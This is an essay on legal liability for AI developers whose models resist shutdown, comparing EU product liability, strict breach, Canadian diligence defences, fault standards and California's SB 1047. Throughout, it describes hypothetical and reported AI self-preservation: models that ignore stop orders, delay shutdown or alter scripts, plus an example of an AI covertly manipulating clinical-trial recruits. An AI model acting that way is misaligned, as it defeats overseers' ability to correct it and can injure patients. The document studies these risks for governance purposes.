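The European Union already has a strict-liability law that covers AI and has no catastrophe threshold. The *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Models already on sale by then stay under the 1985 directive it replaces, unless someone substantially modifies them. The new directive treats software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud, and treats an AI system's provider as its manufacturer.

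The manufacturer pays if a defect in the product causes damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety "that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires, so the court examines the product rather than whether the manufacturer was careless. Under the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product "with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" remains liable when that behaviour causes harm.

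Only human beings can claim under the directive, and only for death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property they don't use exclusively for work, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. If the model resists shutdown and corrupts the patient records, the hospital can't claim, but a patient who receives the wrong drug as a result can.

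The patient must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but the directive makes the defect and the causal link easier to prove. The court presumes a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence as required, if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use, or if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and doesn't have to explain how the model works. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

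The presumption about safety requirements gives a legislature a reason to enact strict breach alongside strict liability, because a safety rule can help victims even if the regulator never enforces it. If EU or national law required models to accept shutdown to protect people from injury, a patient hurt by a model that resisted shutdown could point to the breach, and the manufacturer would have to show that the model was not defective.

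The most relevant of the remaining defences is the development-risk defence, which excuses a manufacturer that proves nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible, regardless of what the company knew. Knowledge that emerges after release also counts while the company can still update the model. Given the published research on shutdown resistance, a developer would struggle to claim that nobody could have discovered it, though the defence might succeed if the trigger was so rare that no feasible test would have found it. A member state can remove the defence for specific categories of product if it can justify this in the public interest.

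A manufacturer can usually avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale, but not if the defect is in software it still controls, including updates. It owes the patient full compensation even if the hospital neglected to fit an off switch. Only carelessness by the patient, or by someone for whom the patient is responsible, can reduce the amount.

### Care and activity

The standard economic argument for strict liability comes from *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980). A developer affects how much harm its model does by deciding how much care to take and how much of the activity to engage in. Activity includes how many customers the developer supplies and what work it lets the model do for them.

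Economists describe the first decision with a simple formula. If the developer spends x on care, the probability of an accident is p(x) and the accident would cause harm h, then the best level of care minimises

x + p(x)h.

A strictly liable developer pays for both its precautions and the harm its system causes, so it has a reason to choose the level of care that is best for society as a whole. Under negligence, a developer avoids liability by taking the care the court requires. If the court sets that level correctly, the developer takes the same care as under strict liability.

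Negligence and strict liability lead to different levels of activity. Suppose that, even with due care, each hospital using the model causes its patients an expected $1,000 of harm a year. Under negligence, the careful developer doesn't pay for this harm, so the model's price doesn't include it. A hospital that values the model at $300 more than the price will buy it, for an overall loss of $700. Under strict liability, the price rises by $1,000. That hospital no longer buys the model, but one that valued it at $5,000 more than the old price still does. The difference between the rules matters more when more risk remains after reasonable precautions, and developers don't know how to eliminate the risk of shutdown resistance.

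A court could correct this by asking whether releasing the model at all was reasonable, but Weil explains in *Your AI Breaks It?* why it probably wouldn't. After a car accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether the driver needed such a large vehicle. A court hearing a negligence claim against a developer would similarly focus on the developer's tests and safeguards.

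Shavell's result is weaker when the victim is a customer. If hospitals knew each model's rate of resistance, they would pay less for a worse one, and the liability rule would make no difference. But they don't know it, and patients usually can't bargain with the developer. The result also changes when victims can reduce the risk themselves. No rule based on care and harm can then make both sides choose the right level of activity, because each side would have to bear the entire loss. Strict liability with a defence for the victim's own carelessness works better when restraining the injurer is more important than restraining the victim. That rule seems right here, but hospitals need the defence to give them a reason to fit the switch, and the ARCH Act doesn't include such a defence.

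Shavell assumes that courts can judge care accurately, that lawsuits cost nothing, and that nobody is especially averse to risk. These assumptions simplify the real world, but the first probably favors negligence over strict liability when a case depends on how a company trained a model.

American courts might hesitate to extend strict liability to AI without legislation. *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (Shavell, 2018) says that they generally require an activity to be uncommon as well as dangerous, and argues that requiring it to be uncommon is a mistake. Using AI is common, although training frontier models is still uncommon. The ARCH Act avoids the dispute by having the legislature declare the activity abnormally dangerous.

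### What the victim no longer has to prove

Under strict liability, the victim also doesn't have to find out what went wrong in training. In a negligence case, the patient has to identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury. Most of the evidence is in the developer's files, and even those may not explain the refusal. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) warns that many AI laboratories disclose too little about their safety measures, testing and governance for outsiders to check safety claims or assign liability.

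The patient still has to prove causation. If a drug pump failed during the ten minutes when the model was refusing to stop, the patient would need logs to show that the model's conduct, and not a worn part in the pump, caused the injury. A regulator enforcing a strict-breach rule would need evidence only of when an authorised person gave the order and when the model stopped.

### Catastrophes too large to pay for

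Liability deters a company only up to the amount that it and its insurer can pay. If a disaster would bankrupt the developer, the developer loses nothing more when the disaster is ten times worse. Weil proposes to address this with punitive damages, which a defendant pays on top of compensation. If a model causes a modest harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, the developer would pay for the harm and for the larger risk that the incident revealed.

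In Weil's example, an AI system running a clinical trial can't recruit enough people honestly, so it manipulates people into taking part without telling its operators. Some of them suffer severe side effects. The damage is limited, but the system has shown that it will deceive people to reach a goal. Weil would make the company pay for the risk of deploying such a system.

The proposal depends on how common such near misses are. Weil calculates that if there were 1,000 near misses for every uninsurable catastrophe, punitive damages could cover a catastrophe 1,000 times larger than the greatest insurable loss. With only ten near misses, they could cover a catastrophe ten times larger than that loss, which would leave the worst risks mostly undeterred. In that case, Weil would consider requiring official approval before release.

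American law would have to change first. Weil's *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* notes that punitive damages currently require malicious or reckless conduct, and that courts have never based them on harm that did not happen. Weil therefore thinks the change is more likely to come through legislation. In replies to readers of the post, Weil also accepts that developers might learn to eliminate the near misses without doing much about the catastrophic risk. For example, a developer could train its model to stop promptly in routine work without changing how it behaves when it has a chance to escape control. To address this, Weil would base the damages largely on how much measures against the small harm would also reduce the catastrophic risk.

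Shutdown resistance seems a natural example of a near miss, since a model that won't stop when a hospital tells it to might one day refuse to stop for anyone. But Weil's remedy requires a plaintiff who has suffered a loss, so it again fails to cover a model that resists shutdown for ten minutes without causing harm. A strict-breach rule would cover that case, and could achieve some of what Weil wants from punitive damages without waiting for someone to get hurt.

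*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) responds to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who see liability mainly as a way to fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. Their view is stronger for shutdown resistance, at least for incidents that do no damage. Liability still has a place once that regulation is in place, since a regulator's fine does not compensate a patient.

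### Objections and replies

Insolvency especially weakens the ARCH Act. The bill's findings describe harm too large for any victim or deployer to absorb or insure against, but the bill doesn't require developers to carry insurance. Joint liability helps only a little, since Weil estimates that it raises the largest harm the law can compensate by less than a factor of ten. Weil would instead require insurance coverage that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities, which would also give a cautious insurer a say before training or release. Insolvency matters less for strict breach, because a legislature can set the fine for each incident at an amount the developer can pay.

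In July 2026, Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, objected that a strict standard imposes a "perfection tax" on AI safety measures. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, defines a manufacturing defect as a departure from the product's intended design. An airbag has such a defect if it fails to inflate in the conditions the designer specified, but not if it inflates as specified and the passenger is still injured. Developers usually express AI safety measures as outcomes to avoid, such as "do not crash". Every crash then departs from the design, and the developer is strictly liable however careful it was.

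Under this reasoning, any lapse from Microsoft's draft code, which forbids its models from resisting shutdown, would be a defect. A competitor that published no such prohibition would be safer in court, so developers would learn to promise less. Geistfeld would ask instead whether the product was more dangerous than consumers expect. Consumers who have received an adequate warning don't expect a safety measure to work every time.

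The objection is strong against liability that depends on the developer's own aims, and a drafter should avoid that kind of liability. It is much weaker against the ARCH Act, which requires no defect, or against a shutdown rule that binds every developer regardless of what it publishes. Geistfeld's remedy also has a weakness, because the patient in the hospital never saw the warning. The EU directive uses a similar test of what the public is entitled to expect, but its recitals state that a manufacturer can't escape liability simply by listing every conceivable side effect.

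Henderson (2026), in *Rethinking Robot Liability*, opposes strict liability for all AI harms. An AI-enabled treadmill and an AI demolition robot pose very different risks, so one rule for both makes little sense. Henderson also argues that negligence and product liability have a long record of adapting to new technology, and that no theory of tort law can justify a separate system for AI alone. It is hard to explain why someone injured by a trained model should not have to prove fault when someone injured by conventional software must.

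The first two arguments do little to weaken the case for a narrow rule. Henderson accepts that tailored legislation is appropriate for activities that could be catastrophic, and a law on shutdown resistance by capable agents could be narrower than the ARCH Act. The argument about unequal treatment is harder to answer. The EU answers it by applying the same rule to all commercial software. A state that adopted only the ARCH Act would have to justify the unequal treatment by the risk that remains after a frontier developer has taken every reasonable precaution, which is a real difference but one of degree.

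The last objection is that it is unfair to punish people for what they couldn't prevent. In *Sault Ste. Marie*, Justice Dickson wrote for the Supreme Court of Canada that there was no evidence that a strict standard made people more careful. Someone who already takes every reasonable precaution has no more to take, and a conviction may make them cynical about the law. It also brings legal costs and disgrace, even when the fine is small. Dickson quoted an English judge's warning that punishing someone for an act they could not be expected to influence amounts to "pouncing on the most convenient victim".

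Shavell's analysis gives a partial reply. A developer that has run out of precautions can still limit where it sells the model, restrict what the model may do, or delay the release. The developer chose to release a model that it knew might resist, and it can usually afford to pay when that happens. This justifies compensation, and probably modest civil fines. It is a much weaker reason to convict a careful developer of a crime, or to impose a fine large enough to close it down.

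### Strict breach with a defence

Canadian law offers a compromise. The city of Sault Ste. Marie hired a company to dispose of its garbage. The company covered several freshwater springs, piled the garbage on top until the mound came within twenty feet of a creek, and polluted the water. A court convicted the company, and prosecutors also charged the city. Four courts considered the city's case before it reached the Supreme Court, and they disagreed about whether prosecutors had to prove a guilty state of mind.

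The Court recognised three kinds of offence. In the first, the prosecution must prove intent, knowledge or recklessness. In the second, it need only prove that the forbidden act occurred, but the defendant is acquitted if it proves that it took all reasonable care. In the third, taking care is no defence. Canadian lawyers call the second kind "strict liability" and the third "absolute liability", so strict breach, as described above, is absolute liability in Canada.

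Offences that protect public welfare, such as pollution, are strict liability offences unless the legislature clearly excludes the defence of reasonable care. The prosecution must prove the act beyond reasonable doubt, but the defendant need only prove its care on the balance of probabilities. Dickson put this burden on defendants because they generally know what they did to avoid the breach, especially when the defendant is a large and complex company. This reasoning fits AI developers well. The city had presented no evidence of its care, so the Court sent the case back for a new trial.

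To use the defence, an employer must show that it set up "a proper system to prevent commission of the offence" and took reasonable steps to make sure the system worked. Under Dickson's approach, whoever can and should control the activity at the point where the pollution happens is responsible for it, and a city can't avoid that responsibility by hiring a contractor. A householder who pays for garbage collection, however, is not responsible if the collector dumps the garbage in a river. By the same reasoning, a developer that runs the model on its own servers resembles the city, while a small clinic that rents access is closer to the householder.

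Britain has used a similar structure for corporate crime. According to GoodCorporation's comparison of the offences, a company has a defence to failing to prevent bribery if it had "adequate procedures", and to failing to prevent the facilitation of tax evasion if it had reasonable procedures. The most recent offence, failure to prevent fraud, came into force on 1 September 2025. CMS's *Failure to prevent fraud offence* reports that it covers organisations that meet at least two of three conditions: more than 250 employees, more than £36 million in turnover, and more than £18 million in assets.

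An organisation is guilty of failure to prevent fraud if an employee, agent or other associated person commits fraud for its benefit. According to the Home Office's *Offence of failure to prevent fraud introduced by ECCTA*, prosecutors don't have to show that managers ordered the fraud or knew about it. The organisation can defend itself by proving that it had reasonable prevention procedures. Miller's *Failure to Prevent Fraud* (2025) adds that it can also do so by proving that it was reasonable to have none.

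A drafter can't simply add shutdown resistance to this list. The British offences begin with somebody else's wrongdoing, and a model commits no fraud, bribery or any other offence. The statute has to define the conduct itself, as Britain's self-driving law does with traffic infractions:

> (1) A developer is in breach if a model that it supplies or operates acts to prevent or delay an authorised shutdown of itself or another AI system, or does not halt within 30 seconds of verifying the order.
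>
> (2) The developer is not liable to a penalty if it proves that it had reasonable procedures to prevent such conduct and took reasonable steps to ensure that they worked.

### Proving diligence for a trained model

Suppose that, near the end of a data migration, the hospital's model resisted an unsigned order to stop. The statute counts the order as authorised because the technician was entitled to give it. Once the regulator proves that the model kept running, the developer has to show that its procedures were reasonable. Its best evidence would be pre-release tests covering the circumstances that published research associates with resistance, including requests that come late in a task and orders that the model can't verify. A developer that tested only early, signed requests would have a weak case, however many tests it ran.

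The developer must also explain what it did with the results. No court should expect a failure rate of zero. But if the tests showed resistance in one run in 500 and the developer released the model anyway, it needs a record of why it thought that was acceptable, what fixes it tried first and what it told customers. Records from before the incident would be far more persuasive than an explanation written for the trial. Kierans and colleagues propose safety documentation based on practice in nuclear energy, aviation software, cybersecurity and healthcare.

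Procedures also have to keep working after release. A developer might reasonably be surprised by the first incident at a hospital in January, but if it changes nothing and the same thing happens in June, the defence should fail. The developer would need to show that it received reports from deployers, investigated them, and corrected the model or restricted its use.

Dickson's wording is hard to apply to emergent conduct. The defence covers someone who took all reasonable steps to avoid "the particular event", so the result depends, as with foreseeability, on how specifically a court describes that event. Hardly any developer will have taken steps aimed specifically at an unsigned order 94% of the way through a data migration. The draft above avoids this problem by referring to "such conduct". A statute could also list the circumstances that a developer must test. Britain published official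 guidance on reasonable procedures before the fraud offence took effect, and a regulator could publish similar guidance on shutdown.

This defence encourages testing, unlike a rule that considers only what the developer knew, because the developer needs its test results to escape a penalty.

However, the defence brings back the problem with negligence. A developer confident that it can prove diligence has little reason to worry about the incidents that remain, or about how many more hospitals it supplies. Weil warns that even the best available practices may not make a model safe enough to release. The draft therefore spares a diligent developer the penalty but not the finding of breach, so the regulator can still order it to fix or withdraw the model. A separate clause could also require the developer to compensate anyone the model injured, regardless of the developer's precautions.

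## Applying a fault-based standard

Under a fault-based standard, the regulator, prosecutor or injured patient must prove that people at the company were at fault. If they can't, the developer has broken no rule, however badly its model behaved. By contrast, a developer relying on a diligence defence has to prove that it was careful.

How hard it is to prove fault depends on the kind the statute requires. The Model Penal Code, a template for criminal law that the American Law Institute published in 1962, ranks four kinds. A person acts purposely if they want the result (most statutes call this intent), and knowingly if they are practically certain that it will follow. They are reckless if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk of it, and negligent if they should have noticed such a risk but didn't. Intent is the hardest to prove and negligence the easiest. Negligence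 is even easier to prove in civil cases, because a claimant need only show a lack of reasonable care, while the Code requires a gross departure from it.

### Intent

An intent test misses almost all emergent conduct, because nobody intends it. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA), in force since January 2026, uses such a test. It forbids developing or deploying an AI system in a way that "intentionally aims" to encourage self-harm, violence or crime, or "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate" against a protected group. Under the Act, a worse outcome for the group does not by itself prove intent to discriminate.

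Suppose a chatbot has learned in training that agreeing with distressed users keeps them talking, and it encourages one of them to hurt themselves. Nobody at the company aimed at this. The Texas attorney general, who enforces the Act, would probably have no case under the self-harm ban, even if employees had seen similar behaviour in tests. A shutdown rule on the same pattern would have the same gap:

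> No person shall develop or deploy an AI system with the intent that it resist shutdown by an authorised person.

The developer of the hospital's model would not be in breach. The rule would cover the stranger who deliberately strips out a model's shutdown training, and perhaps a customer who sets up a model to let nothing stop it. Nobody could break it by accident, so a legislature could fairly attach heavy penalties to it. It is a good rule against sabotage, but it would do very little about models that resist shutdown because of how they were trained.

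The EU AI Act's ban on manipulation is wider. Article 5(1)(a) covers systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" techniques "with the objective, or the effect of" materially distorting people's behaviour, where this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. "Objective" covers a company that sets out to manipulate people, while "effect" can also cover a chatbot that manipulates people without its developer having intended it. The word "purposefully" seems to require intent, but the Commission took the view in its February 2025 guidelines that the provider or deployer need not have intended the manipulation. The Act's recitals make an allowance for distortion that results from factors the provider could not control or reasonably foresee, but only if those factors are external to the system, which a quirk of training is not.

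A drafter can borrow this wording to ban systems that have "the object or effect" of preventing shutdown. But "effect" without any reference to care or foresight makes the breach strict, so a drafter who wants a fault-based rule has to add such a reference.

In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue against intent tests for AI. Many laws make liability depend on what the wrongdoer intended, and current AI programs do not have intentions in the way humans do, so people might escape liability by using software for work that would expose a human to it. Ayres and Balkin would judge the program's behaviour by objective standards and hold the people who design, deploy and use it responsible. The law could presume that people intend the reasonably foreseeable consequences of what they do, or it could impose a duty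 of reasonable care. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, quotes their view that negligence "offers the flexibility needed to respond to emerging challenges".

Their approach also avoids confusing the model's purposes with the developer's. Kimi K3 wrote that it needed to apply a fix before its budget ran out. That statement looks like evidence of the model's purpose, but it is no evidence of what its developer wanted, and a statute like TRAIGA concerns only the developer or deployer.

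### Knowledge and recklessness

A knowledge test has to specify what the developer must know. In the earlier example, 5,000 hospitals each gave ten shutdown orders a year, and the model resisted one order in 10,000. The chance that it would resist at least once during the year is over 99%, but the chance at any particular hospital is about 0.1%. A developer that has measured the rate therefore knows that the model will resist at some hospital, but not which one. Courts seldom treat such statistical certainty as knowledge, since every car manufacturer is certain that some of its cars will kill people. A drafter who wants this certainty to count should require knowledge that the model's rate of resistance exceeds a stated limit.

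More seriously, a developer can avoid knowledge by not testing. American courts treat "wilful blindness" as knowledge, but the Supreme Court set a demanding standard for it in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011). The defendant must believe that a fact is highly probable and take deliberate action to avoid learning of it. A developer that never got round to running shutdown tests would probably not count as wilfully blind.

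A knowledge standard works better once an incident has happened. A hospital can't plausibly claim ignorance if it keeps using a model after its own technicians report that the model won't stop, and neither can a developer that keeps supplying it.

Recklessness requires awareness of a risk, not certainty, and given the published experiments, any serious developer knows that models may resist shutdown. The parties would dispute whether the risk was substantial and unjustifiable. A prosecutor would struggle to show that if the model resisted in one run in 10,000 and every customer had an independent shutdown switch. The case would be much stronger if tests found resistance in one run in 50 and managers released the model without telling customers because a competitor was about to launch. Recklessness is probably the lowest level of fault that justifies criminal penalties for individual officers.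 In American civil cases, it can also expose a company to punitive damages.

### Negligence

A person can be negligent without having wanted the outcome or noticed the risk. In *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, Choi (2024) favours negligence because it examines how carefully people designed, tested, deployed and maintained a system. In Choi's view, laws that focus on the system's technical features let engineers dissociate themselves from the harm it does. The claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused an injury.

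Negligence requires an injury, so the ten-minute holdout can't support a claim. Choi points out that a driver who runs a red light without hitting anyone may get a traffic ticket but is not liable in negligence. A legislature can similarly let a regulator enforce a duty of reasonable care before anyone is hurt.

**Duty.** American courts now generally recognise a broad duty not to create unreasonable risks to others, so defendants rarely dispute this element. The main exception is purely financial loss. If the holdout forces the hospital to cancel appointments and it loses $50,000, but nobody is hurt and nothing is damaged, most courts would limit the hospital to claims under its contract with the developer. Ramakrishnan calls gaps like this a "remedial black hole" and would fill some of them by borrowing from criminal law and the law of intentional wrongs. Developers would, for example,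 have to take care not to release agents that do things that would be fraud if a human did them. This approach helps less with shutdown, because humans have no duty to let others switch them off. A court might borrow from computer-crime law if the model altered a script it had no permission to touch.

**Breach.** The best-known test of carelessness comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour while the employee who should have been on board was away. Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution, B, with the probability of the accident, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. Leaving out the precaution is careless if

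B < P × L.

If a precaution only reduces the risk, the right-hand side is the expected loss it prevents. In the earlier figures, training against shutdown resistance cost $600,000 a year and prevented 80% of losses, which averaged $4,000 a year per hospital. With 500 hospitals, training prevents $1.6 million in losses a year, so a developer that skips it is careless. But if every hospital has fitted an off switch that already prevents 90% of the losses, training prevents only another $160,000 a year, and skipping it is reasonable. With 5,000 hospitals, training prevents another $1.6 million a year even after the switches are fitted, so the developer should do it with or without them.

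The hospitals can make a similar argument. A switch costs $1,000 and averts $3,600 in harm if the developer has done nothing, but only $720 if it has trained the model well. Each side could therefore excuse its own inaction by saying it expected the other to take precautions. A statute can prevent this by assigning the precautions in advance, as the divided duty proposed earlier does.

The formula is less precise than it looks, because nobody knows P. Fable 5's measured rate of resistance, for example, depended heavily on whether the model could check a signature, and conditions differ between hospitals. Jurors don't usually use the formula anyway. Under California's standard instruction, which Ramakrishnan quotes, they decide how "a reasonably careful person" would have acted.

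**Causation.** The patient must show that the developer's carelessness, and not just its model, caused the injury. For example, if the developer never tested what the model does when a stop order arrives late in a task, the patient must show that such a test would have revealed the problem and that the developer would then have fixed the model or held it back. Weil thinks the opacity of AI models will often make this too hard to prove. Ramakrishnan replies that courts relax the requirement when it would defeat a whole class of deserving claims. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a drug overdose case, Guido Calabresi, by then a judge, held that if an act is wrongful because it increases the chance of a certain kind of accident, and that kind of accident happens, a court may infer that the act caused it. Ramakrishnan concedes that this version of the rule may be unusually generous to plaintiffs.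 Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, compares the problem to medical malpractice, where courts have found ways to decide cases even when it is unclear whether better treatment would have saved the patient.

**Foreseeability.** A developer is not liable for consequences too remote or unexpected to anticipate. In Choi's account of the law, the exact way the injury happened doesn't matter as long as the developer should have foreseen harm of that general kind, which favours the patient. It is enough that the developer of the hospital's model should have foreseen that a model might keep working after an order to stop, and that this could hurt people in a hospital, even if it did not foresee an unsigned order near the end of a data migration.

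Choi is unpersuaded by the argument that a model's unpredictable behaviour breaks the chain of causation, because the developer is still responsible for releasing a volatile system without proper controls. The argument is stronger if a third party has retrained the model and it now behaves very differently. Herbosch rejects the view that unpredictable agents make existing tort law unworkable, and thinks the law needs only targeted refinements. One refinement would be to recognise that victims are in different positions, since a driver chooses to use an autonomous car while a hospital patient may not know that AI is involved.

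### What would count as careless

Choi would expect a reasonable developer to know the techniques in common use, but not to adopt research that is not yet established in practice. Following industry standards isn't always enough, because the whole industry may be lagging. For example, it might be careless to reward a model for finishing tasks without giving it any where the right response is to stop. That would have been hard to call careless in 2022, but it is much easier now that developers describe how they train models against related behaviour.

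Careless testing is easier for outsiders to recognise. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after conversations with ChatGPT, are suing OpenAI. According to Ramakrishnan, they allege in their complaint that the company compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week to launch a model a day before a Google release. In its answer, OpenAI says that it tested the model thoroughly and took reasonable steps. A court can decide between these accounts by reading the schedule and the emails, without understanding the inside of a neural network. A developer that dropped its shutdown tests to meet a launch date would face the same kind of evidence.

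After release, a careful developer follows up on reports from its customers. If three hospitals report that a model ignored stop orders, the developer should at least try to reproduce the problem and warn its other customers.

The decision to release is harder to judge. A developer might train and test as well as anyone could and still be left with a small rate of resistance. Weil doubts that a court would ask whether releasing that model was reasonable, but Ramakrishnan replies that releasing it can itself be careless. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it markets a drug that it knows or should know is too harmful for anyone to use. In *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), an English case about a woman hit by a cricket ball, Lord Reid wrote that if people can't play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they shouldn't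 play there at all. Ramakrishnan also found no case in which an AI developer had argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent.

Ramakrishnan is right that courts have the power to do this, but Weil may be closer to how shutdown cases would turn out. The cricket club won in *Bolton* because balls left the ground so rarely that the risk was not substantial. A developer whose model resists one order in 10,000 seems to be in a similar position. Negligence would make developers liable for releasing a model that plainly doesn't follow orders, but it would probably leave patients uncompensated for rare failures in a good one.

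### Easier proof

Even with access to the developer's files, the patient may struggle to find an expert to explain them. Ramakrishnan notes that many independent specialists used to work for the leading companies and may still hold shares in them, or depend on them for access to models. Ramakrishnan proposes reducing this difficulty with a "malfunction doctrine", which would let a jury infer carelessness from a model's behaviour alone if that behaviour was clearly flawed. A stronger version would require the developer to prove that it took reasonable care.

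Courts would need a definition of malfunction, and Ramakrishnan considers two. The first is conduct that would be a serious crime or intentional wrong if a human did it, which again fits shutdown resistance badly. The second is conduct that violates a clear safety expectation, which fits well because almost everyone expects a machine to stop when its operator tells it to. A statute could settle the question by declaring shutdown resistance a malfunction. With the more aggressive version, the result would be close to the Canadian approach of strict breach with a defence of reasonable care, though a patient could still sue only if injured.

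A legislature can also define carelessness in advance. American courts often treat the violation of a safety statute as proof of negligence, a doctrine called negligence per se. If the law required specified shutdown tests, a patient could prove carelessness by showing that the developer had skipped them.

Choi suggests that customary care might suit AI developers better than reasonable care. Courts apply this standard to doctors and lawyers, who are not liable if they follow an established practice in their field, even a minority one. It leaves room for different approaches while methods are changing quickly. But there are only a handful of frontier developers, so each could strongly influence the standard that applies to it. A drafter should therefore probably use custom as evidence of reasonable care, not as a substitute for it.

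### Disasters that would bankrupt the developer

Ramakrishnan also argues that negligence gives better incentives than strict liability when a disaster would cost more than the developer owns. In one of the article's examples, a company with $5 billion in assets can choose among three safety programmes to reduce the risk of a $200 billion catastrophe. The last two columns here follow from those figures:

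| Safety programme | Cost | Remaining risk | Expected harm to society | Developer's own expected loss if always liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10m | 1% | $2,000m | $50m |
| Advanced | $50m | 0.5% | $1,000m | $25m |
| Comprehensive | $200m | 0.1% | $200m | $5m |

By the Hand formula, the developer should choose the comprehensive programme, since it costs $150 million more than the advanced one and averts $800 million more in expected harm. Under strict liability, though, the developer can't lose more than its $5 billion. Its costs and expected loss together come to $60 million with the basic programme, $75 million with the advanced and $205 million with the comprehensive, so it chooses the basic one.

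A negligence standard can change this choice because a developer that takes enough care is not liable. If courts would accept the advanced programme as reasonable, the developer pays $50 million for it instead of $60 million for the basic one, and upgrades. On these figures, negligence gives the developer too little incentive to adopt the comprehensive programme, although Ramakrishnan thinks the incentive would be significant. If courts applied the Hand formula correctly and insisted on the comprehensive programme, a developer interested only in money would keep the basic one and accept a 1% chance of bankruptcy. It would then take less care than if courts had accepted the advanced programme. Compulsory insurance or direct regulation would be needed to make the developer adopt the comprehensive programme.

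### SB 1047

In 2024, California came close to enacting a standard of reasonable care for frontier models. The first version of SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener, required something near a guarantee, but the final version used the language of negligence. The bill covered catastrophes, such as weapons that cause mass casualties or cyberattacks that do $500 million of damage. It also required developers to be able to shut down the models they controlled, though it had no rule against a model resisting shutdown.

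Under an early version of the bill, described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, a developer could make a "positive safety determination" if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. By May, the bill called this a "limited duty exemption". SIIA (2024), a software industry association, objected in a coalition letter that the new term was "a distinction without a difference", because the definition was the same. A developer that could not exclude the possibility still had to meet all the bill's requirements.

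The 5 June amendment to the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) replaced "reasonably exclude the possibility" with "provide reasonable assurance", and added that reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". The industry coalition had attacked the old test, and Wiener later said that earlier amendments were meant to accommodate open-source developers, according to Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions*. Neither fact establishes who asked for the new wording.

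The next change can be traced more clearly to a letter of 23 July, in which Anthropic (2024) objected that the state could sue a company over the quality of its safety testing before any harm had occurred, while best practices were still being researched. Anthropic asked the legislature to hold companies responsible for actual catastrophes instead, and to make the quality of a company's safety plan a factor in deciding whether it had exercised "reasonable care". The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) opposed the bill outright, arguing in a letter of 2 August that SB 1047 extended liability well beyond existing tort law and that auditors had no standard measures of AI safety to apply.

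In mid-August, Wiener changed "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" throughout the bill. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a sponsor of the bill, explains that the bill moved to this fault-based standard because a model may do things its developer did not expect, so the developer cannot foresee every harm. The amendments also made a developer's investigation of risks relevant to whether it had taken reasonable care. The text that the California Legislature passed at the end of August refers to a "duty to take reasonable care to avoid producing" a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

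The three wordings would have required different things of a developer whose model showed no resistance in shutdown tests. A developer required to reasonably exclude the possibility of resistance would have needed evidence about situations it hadn't tested. One required to give reasonable assurance would have needed good grounds for saying that the model would not resist. One required to take reasonable care would only have had to test and train the model as a sensible developer would, even if the results left real doubt. However, the final bill separately prohibited release if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

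The bill paired its weaker wording with weaker enforcement. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* explains that courts could impose fines for most violations only if the violation caused harm or posed an imminent risk to public safety. In a second letter, Anthropic (2024) noted that auditors would still have to measure compliance with a bill that included the words "reasonable care", though it did not expect this to lead to unnecessary enforcement before any harm occurred. An auditor can easily check whether a test took place, but must use judgment to decide whether the developer took reasonable care.

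Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he objected that the bill applied stringent standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them, and that it lacked a basis in empirical analysis of how AI systems were developing. He did not object to reasonable care, so the veto is weak evidence against that standard.

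In 2025, California took another route by enacting SB 53, which codifies commitments that companies had already made voluntarily, according to the Office of Senator Wiener. Like New York's RAISE Act, it requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. SB 53's findings mention developers "taking due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks, as Ramakrishnan notes, but a finding does not create a duty. A developer that carelessly releases a model that resists shutdown is therefore still liable mainly under ordinary negligence law, and only if someone is hurt.

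### Does liability discourage testing?

Ramakrishnan defends negligence but thinks any form of liability has a serious side effect, because it may discourage companies that care mainly about their own finances from testing their models for dangers. If a test reveals a danger, the results can help a victim prove that the model caused the harm. They also show that the company knew of the risk, which may lead to punitive damages. Manufacturers of other products have the same incentive, but regulators often require them to test. Society depends unusually heavily on AI developers to discover the risks of their own models, because they have most of the experts and information.

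Suppose a test would show that a model sometimes ignores orders to stop. Retraining it would cost $3 million and avert only $1 million of expected harm, so under the Hand formula the developer may reasonably leave the model as it is. But once the developer has the result on file, an injured patient's lawyer can tell the jury that the company knew about the problem, calculated the cost and did nothing. A developer that never ran the test avoids that accusation. The disincentive to test is strongest for flaws that are expensive to fix. If a fix is cheap, the developer gains by finding the flaw and removing it.

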